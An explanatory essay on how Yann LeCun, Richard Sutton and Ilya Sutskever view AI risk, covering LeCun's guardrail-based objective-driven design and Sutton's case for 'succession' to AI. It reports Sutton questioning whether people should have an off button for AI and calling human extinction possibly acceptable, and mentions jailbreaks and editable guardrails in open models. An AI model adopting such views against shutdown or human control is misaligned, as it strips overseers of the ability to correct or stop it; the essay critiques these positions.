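# Views on AI risk held by prominent skeptics of language-model scaling

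## What the scaling skeptics agree on and what that leaves open

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever are computer scientists whose research underlies much of today's artificial intelligence. All three doubt that large language models, the industry's main product, will become a general intelligence if companies simply keep making them bigger. They disagree widely about how dangerous a general intelligence would be. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Sutton expects AI, or people augmented by AI, to take over the leading role from present-day humans, and encourages others to think positively about it. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and when an interviewer asked him how to make advanced AI go well, he answered that "the whole problem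 is the power."

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that developers first train to predict text and usually train further with feedback and rewards. Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) while keeping the same basic method. Companies liked scaling because adding more of these known ingredients gave a better model, which made the investment low-risk. A scaling skeptic holds that scaling language models will not by itself yield general intelligence, roughly the all-round competence of a human. Scaling skeptics need not agree on anything else, and one can still expect superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses the best humans at almost every mental task, within a decade or two.

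In the debate over risk, alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its designers or humanity intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that matter. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. A badly aligned program is a nuisance if its owner can still switch it off, and a well-aligned one that nobody can switch off may do no harm as long as its aims stay good.

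### Three insiders and their objections

LeCun built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, a design that phone cameras and driver-assistance systems still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Forlini notes that he is the only one of these three "godfathers" who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. Sutton shared the 2024 award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Nichols (2026) notes in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that he also wrote the textbook on it. Sutskever now says the age of scaling is over, but he helped run OpenAI, the company that made scaling famous. He co-founded it and was its chief scientist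 until 2024, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Before that, he co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom.

LeCun argues that language models cannot foresee the results of actions because they lack a proper world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a world model as the part of an AI system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system imagines taking. A system with a world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a given goal. A pure language model does no such search and just produces one word after another. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, which LeCun grants is search of "a very primitive form." He does not think text can supply what is missing, because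 he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much information through vision as the biggest models have from all public text. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on his October 2026 visit to Seoul, he makes exceptions for mathematics and software, where he accepts that AI now does more than replay what people already know.

Sutton makes a more basic objection, that language models have no goals. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview (Patel, *Richard Sutton*) that predicting the next word changes nothing in the world and so cannot count as a goal. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. Patel objected that a model with a gold medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad surely wanted to get the problems right. Sutton accepted this for mathematics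 but not for the physical world, which he said a system has to learn about by acting. He wants continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after people start using it and has no separate training phase.

Sutskever is puzzled that models do very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, may introduce a second one and then bring back the first when this is pointed out. In Patel's interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he explains this by saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He likens today's models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practicing for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a better career from a student who did really well after only 100 hours. He expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out."

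These diagnoses overlap, but a reader could accept one objection and reject the other two. LeCun expects progress from systems that learn to predict in abstract terms from video and other sensor data, while Sutton emphasizes action and reward. Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient," while Sutskever, when Patel raised a doubt about one technique, teased him for a "lack of faith in deep learning." There is also disagreement about how Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" applies to language models. "The Bitter Lesson" holds that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that rely on computation and experience, and many people took it as an argument for scaling language models. Sutton himself suspects that these models will be the next to lose, because they contain so much human writing.

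LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever all measure AI against natural intelligence. LeCun uses the example of a four-year-old. Sutton says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Sutskever uses the example, which he credits to LeCun, of a teenager who can drive after ten hours of practice.

### Another route, and when it might arrive

The yardstick matters because children and squirrels exist. An argument that people learn far better than these machines gives no reason to think that machines can never learn that well, and Sutskever draws the opposite conclusion: the human case is "a proof that it can be done." (He adds one reservation, that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the job harder.)

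LeCun complained in July 2025 that a soundbite had distorted his view of language models. In the transcript published in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he calls them "a dead end if you are interested in reaching human-level AI" but considers them useful for much else, and he expects future systems to keep using them to turn thoughts into language. In the same conversation, he said he had "no doubt" that AI would one day match or surpass human intelligence in pretty much all domains. Sutton also says, "We will reach superintelligence," and treats this as one of the safer claims in a longer argument.

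All three are also trying to build it. LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, which develops world models (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In July 2026, Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts. That same month, Sutskever's company gained access to Vera Rubin, a computing platform from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

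Doubt about scaling therefore offers little comfort by itself to someone who fears superintelligence. If the skeptics are right, superintelligence may arrive later, and it may be a different kind of machine that people have to control. Any estimate of the delay is a forecast, and the exact wording of these forecasts matters.

Sutskever gives the plainest timeline. In November 2025, Patel asked him when there would be a system that can learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years, which puts it between about 2030 and 2045.

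At the World AI Conference on July 19, 2026, Sutton told Chinese reporters that the median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence was 2040, though it might come 10 years earlier or 20 years later. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) presents 2040 as the industry's median. Sutton passed it on to young people planning their careers, and it may also be his own estimate. He was clearly speaking for himself that day when he predicted that within eight years the field will accept learning from experience as widely as it accepts language models now.

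LeCun gave his most recent dated forecast in a lecture on April 1, 2026, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years researchers might, at most, see themselves as "on a good path towards human intelligence — but not yet at human intelligence." He expected it to take a while because everything in 70 years of AI research had proved harder than people thought. Nine months earlier, he had also named five years as the shortest time to a good path, so his earliest date is now nine months later. But he had also said then that AI that matches or surpasses people might arrive "possibly within the next decade," which sounds considerably sooner than the Brown lecture suggested.

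These numbers refer to different milestones. Sutskever's is for a system that can learn any job. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows rather little on the first day, and he points out that a human being, who also has to learn on the job, would fail the usual definition of general intelligence. LeCun dislikes the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. His five years end when researchers believe they have the right method, before the machine itself is built. He is also the only one of the three to give no latest date. Still, even 2060, the late end of Sutton's range, falls within the working lives of today's students.

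### Five questions that decide a view of risk

If the three men roughly agree that language models alone will not reach human-level AI and that something else will, their disagreement about danger must come from their answers to five other questions. The full case for fearing a loss of control requires an unwelcome answer to all five, so one well-supported welcome answer is enough to reject it, and two people who are unafraid may be relying on different answers.

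1. Will anyone build AI that surpasses people, and how soon? Someone who answers "never" can stop here, because the other four questions do not arise. The date matters separately from the yes or no. Twenty years leave more room than five for safety research and for legislation, provided that somebody uses them.

2. Will such AI gather power? A very capable machine might sit idle between requests, as a calculator does. It might also acquire money, computers and influence, either because these help with whatever it is trying to do or because people keep handing it work that it does better than they can. Sutton thinks it inevitable that the most intelligent things around gain resources and power. LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, pictures scientists directing AI systems that are better at research than they are, and says "we will still be their boss."

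3. Can its designers fix what it wants? This is the alignment problem in its most concrete form, and the answer may depend on the kind of machine, which is where the technical objections come back in. Goals that an engineer writes down pose one problem and goals that a system picks up from rewards or examples pose another. LeCun told his audience at Brown University that an agent unable to predict the consequences of its actions "might be dangerous," so for him the move away from language models is partly a move toward safety. There is also the matter of what to fix the goals to. When Patel proposed giving AI good values, Sutton asked whether there were any universal ones that everybody could agree on.

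4. Will failures come gradually enough for people to correct them? Airplanes and the Linux operating system became reliable, as Patel put it to Sutskever, mostly because people used them, noticed what went wrong and repaired it. That method works while the early failures are small and visible. LeCun expects them to be: AI advances gradually across many fields, he said in Seoul, as 박 reports, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and dominate humanity. Patel described a way it might go otherwise, in which copies of a single learner take up every job in the economy at once and pool what they have learned. Such a system could become superintelligent in effect without anyone having improved its design.

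5. Would it be bad if humans lost control? Most people would say yes before the sentence was finished. Sutton does not take it for granted. Most of humanity, he observes, has never had any say over who controls the atom bombs, and he rates the species' record so far as far from perfect. Anyone who shares his doubt could accept the gloomiest answer to each of the other four questions and still look forward to the result, and no experiment on a machine would show that person to be wrong.

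## LeCun: AI built around hard-wired objectives can be kept under control

LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain, but he does not expect people to lose control of them. His confidence comes mostly from his answer to the third question. He thinks designers can hard-wire a machine's objectives if they build a different kind of system from a language model. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which came out five months before ChatGPT, sketches a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the ones with the lowest cost. The machine's makers decide what counts as a cost. He now calls this objective-driven AI. He acknowledges that almost all the ideas in the paper came from other people and that he mainly put them together.

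Nobody has built the complete system, so LeCun's safety claims are about a design that other people can examine but cannot yet test at full scale. He warned in the paper that the path was "likely riddled with unforeseen obstacles" and would probably take many years. He named the world model as the main obstacle, and his company, AMI Labs, is now working on it.

### The parts of the machine

Suppose that engineers had finished LeCun's objective-driven AI and put it into a household robot, and that a family asks the robot to clear the dinner table. LeCun likes to use this example. In the slides for his March 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he points out that any 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, while no robot can do it. He still held this view in October 2026, when he told an audience in Seoul that robots could not match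 what a 10-year-old does without any training (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

The robot's perception module turns camera images into an estimate of the state of the room: where the plates are, which are dirty, and that a toddler is sitting on the rug. The world model predicts, for example, that the top plate would slide off if the robot tilted the stack. LeCun's preferred method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, so it can leave out details like the folds of the tablecloth while keeping the plates.

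An actor module proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states, along with the cost of each. The configurator sets up the other modules for each task. If the task is to clear the table, for example, it primes perception to pick out dishes and is supposed to break the task into subgoals.

The remaining module, the cost module, reduces each state to a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort." The robot acts only to keep this number low over time. The number is the sum of two parts, and LeCun's case for safety depends on how they differ.

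Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and no later learning changes it. For a robot, LeCun would include counterparts of pain and hunger, such as excessive force on a joint or a low battery. He also suggests social drives, so that the robot would find people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, an account of the design by his former employer, Meta AI, also lists the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a source of discomfort.

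The critic, by contrast, is trainable and learns to forecast future intrinsic cost. To train it, the system takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that followed soon after, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's forecast. After the system has seen a few plates break, for example, the critic would forecast a high cost when a stack wobbled, before anything fell. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the source of pain and the critic to the source of fear, and he concludes that such machines will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions."

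LeCun would fix the intrinsic cost, though nearly everything else in the machine learns, because a changeable one might allow "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors." A robot that could retrain its own discomfort might reduce it by ceasing to register broken plates, which is easier than carrying plates carefully.

### Planning as a search for the cheapest future

With these parts in place, planning is a minimization problem. Let s₀ be the state of the room as the robot perceives it and aₜ its action at step t. The world model, Pred, supplies each later state: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ). The robot then looks for the sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimizes

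K(sₙ) + Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ(sₜ)

Here K is the task cost, which measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal of a clear table. Each G is a guardrail, a built-in cost that rises when a predicted state is harmful, and w is its weight. The sums run over all the guardrails and predicted states, so a plan that ends well but hurts somebody halfway through still scores badly.

This version follows LeCun's 2024 slides. The 2022 paper gives a more general version, in which the cost of a state is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), the intrinsic cost plus the critic's "trainable cost." Both are weighted sums of smaller terms, and the robot adds up C over all the predicted states. The guardrails belong to IC, while subgoals such as "stack the plates" belong mainly to TC.

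In an example with invented numbers, the formula's guardrail is the probability of bumping into a person, with a weight of 1,000, and electricity use has a small weight.

| Plan | Task cost | Weighted collision risk | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry everything straight across the rug | 0 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Make two trips around the sofa | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stand still | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

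The robot makes two trips. If a chair blocked the way around the sofa, it would stand still, because the penalty for a dirty table is lower than the penalty for the shortcut. With a weight of 50 instead of 1,000, the penalty for the shortcut would be only 6.5, and the robot would take it. A guardrail in this formula works as a ban only if its weight is so high that no task can make up for the penalty.

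The actor proposes a plan, the world model simulates it and the cost module adds up the cost. LeCun wants all the modules to be differentiable, which means the system can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total. The actor uses this to improve the plan and repeats the process until the cost stops falling, so the robot does not have to list every possible plan. The robot then carries out only the first action or the first few, looks at the room again and makes a new plan. If the toddler has crawled toward the sofa in the meantime, the new plan starts from the toddler's new position.

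Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control and have used predictive models this way since the 1950s. They usually wrote the model by hand as a set of equations. Nobody can write equations that describe a family dining room, so LeCun wants the machine to learn its model, largely by watching.

Because the toddler might also crawl the other way, the world model produces several possible futures for one plan, and the robot can minimize either the average cost or the worst-case cost. Long tasks require planning on several levels. LeCun's example in the slides is a trip from his New York office to Paris. "Get to the airport" becomes a target for a lower level, which has to find a taxi, and so on down to the movements of standing up and walking out. He puts guardrails on every level, so a plan that looks harmless in outline can still violate a guardrail in its details.

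LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his design and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. The configurator also matters for safety because it sets the weights in the cost module. He recommends letting it adjust the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, since anything more complex could make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control.

The robot can also act in a faster mode. Planning takes up its whole world model, so it can train a reflex-like policy to copy the actions its planning has produced, much as a person stops thinking about how to wipe a table. The robot then goes directly from perception to action without using the world model or the cost, and the guardrails influence its behavior only through the earlier plans the policy learned to copy. LeCun's safety argument is therefore strongest for the slower planning mode.

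### Safety by construction and safety by fine-tuning

In his slides, LeCun asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." Developers usually control a language model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples or ratings of good and bad answers. Fine-tuning makes bad answers less likely, but it does not add a step in which the system predicts the consequences of an answer and rejects the answer if they are harmful. For this reason, LeCun considers language models intrinsically unsafe.

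He also makes the complaint mathematically. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of making the answer wrong, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer would be right about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. In slides from 2024, LeCun concluded that this was "not fixable" without a major redesign. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, and it fits poorly with what models have done since. LeCun also listed mathematics in the slides among the things language models are not good for, a view he no longer holds.

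His point that fine-tuning cannot cover every question has held up better. He told Manyika in their 2026 conversation that developers can fine-tune a model on the questions people commonly ask, but there is "always a long tail" of others. He was talking about wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to harmful ones, because someone who wants a harmful answer will try uncommon questions to get it. At the Seoul event, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he said that users can still "jailbreak" language models, or get around their safety limits with specially worded prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them completely.

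In an objective-driven system, the user's request would enter the formula as the task cost K. The guardrails are separate terms that the user cannot access. A clever request could give the robot a bad task, but it could not lower the cost of hitting the toddler. The planner applies the guardrails before it outputs any action, even in situations nobody foresaw during training. This is what LeCun means by safety by construction. It requires a world model that predicts the harm and a guardrail that registers it, which is why he emphasizes prediction so often.

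He also thinks objectives are easier to write than behavior. Engineers could program a response to each situation, but the program fails when something unexpected happens. They could also have the machine copy an expert or infer the expert's objective from what the expert does. LeCun prefers to state the objective directly and let the machine find the behavior, because a machine with an objective can adapt when conditions change. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and Yoshua Bengio all doubt that this would keep a very capable system safe.

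LeCun told the Seoul audience that building such checks is an engineering problem, though not a simple one. According to 박, he also said that day that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This can be reconciled with his calling the models intrinsically unsafe if fine-tuning is enough for systems as limited as he believes today's are, but not for the powerful ones to come. On this reading, he is calm because he considers today's AI weak and expects developers to build future AI differently.

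### Submission and empathy as drives

In August 2025, LeCun proposed two guardrails much broader than the ones about toddlers and plates. He was replying to Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner, who had told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts." Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He wanted superintelligent AI to care about people as a mother cares about her baby, so that it would protect them even when it was far more powerful than they were.

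LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. He said AI systems should be hard-wired so that they can only act to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two key guardrails, and said many simple ones would also be needed, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals. He suggested that people's readiness to care for other helpless creatures, even those of other species, might be a side effect of the drive evolution gave them to look after their children.

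The 2022 design already included empathy, as discomfort the robot would feel at human pain. Submission is a bigger addition, since the paper's social drives only had the robot seek human company and praise. In the formula, submission might be a cost that rises steeply in any predicted state where a person has said "stop" and the robot is still moving. The robot would then put down the plates when told to stop, even if it had almost finished.

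The two men agree less than LeCun's reply implies. Hinton brought up mothers because he thought efforts to keep AI submissive would fail, since systems much smarter than people would find ways around them. A mother looks after her baby without obeying it, and sometimes has to overrule it. LeCun wants the machine both to care about people and to obey them, and he expects its obedience to last because obedience is part of its objective.

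### The case against extinction fears

Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted LeCun calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous." He has not changed his mind in 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them, and he blames the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face on leaky sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which developers test software). In Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He makes several separate arguments for his view, and a reader may find some much better than others.

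LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He thinks people who fear superintelligence often confuse two traits that happen to occur together in humans, because they reason from a history in which the cleverer or better-equipped group tended to subdue the others. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that the desire to dominate has to be hard-wired into a creature, and that social species such as humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have it. Orangutans are almost as smart as people, he said, but lack this desire because they live mostly alone. In his view, a machine could therefore be brilliant and have no interest in being in charge. He also sees nothing humiliating in working with machines that surpass people. He wrote in his 2024 slides that "we should welcome that not fear it," because the total intelligence available to humanity will increase.

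LeCun also argues that a machine's lack of ambition need not be left to luck, because engineers choose its drives. Animals got their drives from evolution, which favored whatever helped them survive and reproduce. In the 2022 paper, he writes that the design of the intrinsic cost determines "the nature of the agent's behavior," and an engineer who does not want a machine that seeks power can leave out that drive and build in submission. This is the most important of these arguments because it is meant to hold for a machine of any intelligence. A smarter planner would be better at finding low-cost plans, but the costs would stay the same.

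He also expects AI to improve gradually, partly because he does not believe in a secret breakthrough. He told Manyika that human-level AI is still a scientific question on which "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas," and he dismissed the notion that ten people working in secret could solve it within a few years. If the ideas come one at a time from many laboratories, the rest of the world will see them coming and have similar machines of its own. The first systems of the new type would be no smarter than a cat or a rat, and engineers could get the guardrails right before building anything smarter.

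LeCun told the Seoul audience that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, 박 reports. This point will become less persuasive as systems improve. The argument from gradual progress covers future systems, but it depends on the improvement being slow and visible enough for people to react.

LeCun has compared AI to aircraft for years. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In 2023, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Jet engines are dangerous in principle, yet passengers trust them with their lives on long flights over oceans because engineers improved them over decades of testing, without first needing a theory of jet safety. On this view, researchers cannot do much about the safety of superintelligence until they know roughly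 what it will look like, and LeCun believes that the people who worry most are looking at the wrong design.

The analogy also explains why he is impatient with talk of doom. He told Forlini that it is "incredibly destructive" for Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI to say that AI could kill everyone, because it terrifies the public. He also called it the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He suspects many people in AI safety of having an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement long preoccupied with the dangers of AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and its followers at AI companies paranoid. These opinions about why other people are afraid don't support his claim that the machines will be safe, which depends on his arguments about drives, pace and engineering.

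### Concentrated control and open models

LeCun does worry about agents that cannot foresee the results of their actions, and about careless companies. When reporters in Seoul asked about recent AI-related attacks on Korean financial firms, he said, according to 金融界, that companies were deploying agents without enough expertise in cybersecurity. But he worries most that a few companies will control the AI that everyone depends on. He told Fridman that he saw this concentration of power through proprietary systems as "a much bigger danger than everything else."

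LeCun's 2024 slides predict that people will soon use AI assistants, perhaps in smart glasses, for everything they do in the digital world. They will ask the assistants the questions they now put to search engines, newspapers and each other. He argues that whoever trains the assistants will influence what billions of people read and believe. If the assistants all come from a handful of firms on the American West Coast or in China, cultures, languages and political views outside those firms can't count on a fair hearing. He told Fridman that the world needs many different AI systems for the same reason it needs a free and diverse press.

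Few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch. LeCun's remedy is open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, examine and adapt them. A university in Senegal or a newspaper in Korea could then build its own assistant by adapting a model that someone else paid to train. Meta released its Llama models this way while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, so his position matched his employer's strategy, but he has continued to argue for openness since leaving.

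He is now also chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to distribute the training as well. Nam describes it as an effort, led by an industry group called the AI Alliance, to build a large model by federated learning. In federated learning, each participating country or company keeps its data, trains a copy of the model on it, and sends back only what the copy has learned. The organizers combine these updates into a shared model. If the project works, no single government or firm would own the model or the data behind it.

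LeCun sees warnings about extinction as a threat in themselves, because they give governments and companies a reason to restrict access to AI. This accounts for much of his hostility toward Amodei. The Decoder reports a post in which he suggested that Amodei might have a "huge superiority complex" and believe that only he is enlightened enough to have access to AI, while the masses are "too stupid or immoral" for it. In June 2026, he compared blocking an AI because one thinks it dangerous to medieval obscurantism (Alcolea, 2026, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*). He is more flexible about the publication of research. He conceded to Manyika that safety or geopolitics could justify a higher bar for making work public, but warned that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down."

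In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is supposed to be beyond the reach of learning and outside modification, but if the model is open, anyone who downloads the whole system can edit any part of it, including the guardrails. Hard-wiring protects a family from changes their robot might make to itself, but not from a burglar who installs an altered copy. LeCun's answer to misuse is that defenders will have better AI. 金融界 reports that he expects AI to favor defenders in cybersecurity in the long run, because they usually have more resources than attackers and can share what they know more openly.

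## Sutton: succession to AI is inevitable and can be welcomed

Sutton thinks leading power will inevitably pass from people to AI or augmented humans. He calls this succession and thinks people can be proud of it. LeCun, by contrast, wants guardrails so that people can stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves.

The prediction could be right even if the pride is misplaced. Sutton claims no special authority on such matters. He told a conference in Edmonton in May 2025 that he spends his days "in the scientific trenches" programming algorithms and that philosophy is just a hobby, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

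### The four premises

Sutton briefly argued for succession in his September 2025 interview with Patel. His argument has four premises, all of which he regards as "clear and sure to happen."

Sutton's first premise is that no government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and that people do not agree on how to run the world. He did not explain how this premise supports his argument, but it presumably rules out a collective decision to stop research on superintelligence. If one country banned it, researchers elsewhere could carry on.

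His second premise is that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, by which he means more than building a machine that performs well. He complained to Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because nobody really knows what information has gone into them. He hopes for something much simpler. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that in the MIT lecture he imagined a core design of "something like five pages of code" and contrasted it with Windows, which would fill many books.

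His own candidate is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge." An OaK agent starts with no built-in facts about the world and sets itself small problems, much as a baby tries to make a toy repeat a sound. It learns a skill for solving each problem, then learns to predict the results of using it. Sutton admitted at MIT that he had no large-scale examples, because neural networks still cannot reliably learn new things without forgetting old ones. He sounds confident that this will change. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a summary of his later conversation with investors, quotes him calling such forgetting "totally curable."

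In March 2025, Sutton put the chance that someone would create human-like intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. The median of 2040 that he mentioned to reporters in Shanghai in July 2026 matches that earlier estimate.

Sutton's third premise is that researchers will not stop at human level. He gave no separate reason for it in the interview, but one reason is that without a world authority, nobody is in a position to call a halt. Another can be drawn from his earlier remark to Patel that a digital intelligence could learn once and pass everything on to its copies, whereas every human child has to learn about the world from the beginning. Sutton thought this would be "a huge savings." Still, NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Singapore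 in June 2025 that creating superintelligent agents would take several decades.

The fourth premise is that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because the other three would still be true if highly intelligent machines owned nothing and made no decisions. LeCun denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but Sutton does not mention such a wish in his premise, and machines might also gain power because people kept handing them decisions. Sutton did not tell Patel whether he had in mind machines seeking power or people handing it to them.

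From these premises he concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable." This prediction gives no date and does not require AI to be hostile or humans to die out. It would come true if the augmented grandchildren of people now alive ran everything in 2100, or if machines killed everyone. Sutton himself told Patel that the outcomes could be good, less good or bad.

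Sutton had been less careful in Singapore three months before the interview, when he called the result of developing AI an "unalloyed good" for the world. His statement in the interview fits his argument better, since none of the four premises implies that succession will go well. Patel accepted the premises and the conclusion, then spent the rest of the conversation asking why anyone should feel comfortable about succession.

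### From replication to design

Explaining why he feels positive about succession, Sutton told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds and to think better, so finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for both science and the humanities. He then asked his listeners to set aside their human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe."

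Sutton sees four great stages: dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. He calls humans, animals and plants replicators because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Two parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. An engineer who understands a design can change it deliberately and much faster than evolution could. Sutton thinks replication may disappear altogether once AIs can design other AIs. He had already put this idea in the title of his May 2025 talk in Edmonton, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Sutton, 2025). In that talk he also said that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create machines that will themselves design new things.

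The contrast between replication and design is less sharp in the kind of AI Sutton wants to build. Someone who read five pages of code might understand how an OaK agent learns, but not what it had come to believe after ten years in the world. Its makers would understand it much as a biologist with a perfect theory of brain development would understand a particular person.

Sutton relies on a feeling of kinship to support the claim that each stage is better than the one before. The order of the stages does not show this either. People can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide "they're not us" and be horrified. This feels to him like a choice, though he finds that odd because people hold their views so strongly that they hardly seem chosen.

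Patel objected that kinship with our successors does little to show that we should welcome them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who holds power. That may be true, but their lack of influence does not make a bad successor any better.

Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who counts Sutton among the "cheerful apocalyptics," people untroubled that AI might push humanity aside. Comparing AI to a child, Sutton asked Price whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. He said most discussion of AI assumes that people should have such a button for it.

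Sutton's nonprofit, the Openmind Research Institute, is working with a Chinese company on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a laboratory for robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error. 金 reports that he wants to treat the robots as individuals who can grow, bring them up carefully until their minds mature, and guide them into human society, which they would serve. His comparison to parenthood is limited here, since parents do not usually raise children to serve.

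Price also asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the excerpts published in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe at the moment, but he could imagine a time when they were not. If humans were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could," he thought their extinction "would be OK." He did not say that humans are holding the universe back, but he did accept that a good enough universe could justify the loss of every human. Many people who agree with his forecast would reject that view.

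### Entitlement and consent

Sutton told Patel that how people feel about succession depends partly on how they feel about the present. Those who think the current situation is really good have reason to be suspicious of change. Sutton thinks it is "pretty bad," so he is open to change.

Patel replied that a Russian in the early 1900s could have seen that the tsar was governing badly and agreed that the country needed change, but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton granted that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, but added that they should recognize their limits and not feel entitled to have things always go their way because humans were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have over the future.

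Sutton advises people to work on things closer to home, because they have some control over their own lives and families and much less over the long-term course of humanity. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future must develop in a particular way, because other people will insist on something else, which will lead to conflict. The lack of a shared view, the first premise of his argument that nobody can stop succession, is also, in his view, a reason why nobody should try to plan the future for everyone.

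Patel suggested teaching AI the sort of general principles that parents teach children, such as honesty and refusing to do harm. Sutton did not object, and proposed that people should also try to ensure that change is voluntary "rather than imposed on people." He called this "a very important point," and it was his only firm requirement in the discussion of succession.

The consent condition rules out more than Sutton's tone suggests. An AI that chose to wipe out humanity, as he discussed with Price, would violate it because nobody would have consented. The condition is easier to apply to augmentation, since a person can decline an implant. But Sutton did not say whose consent is needed when one laboratory's decision to build a superintelligence would affect everyone, and that case is central to the dispute over whether to welcome succession.

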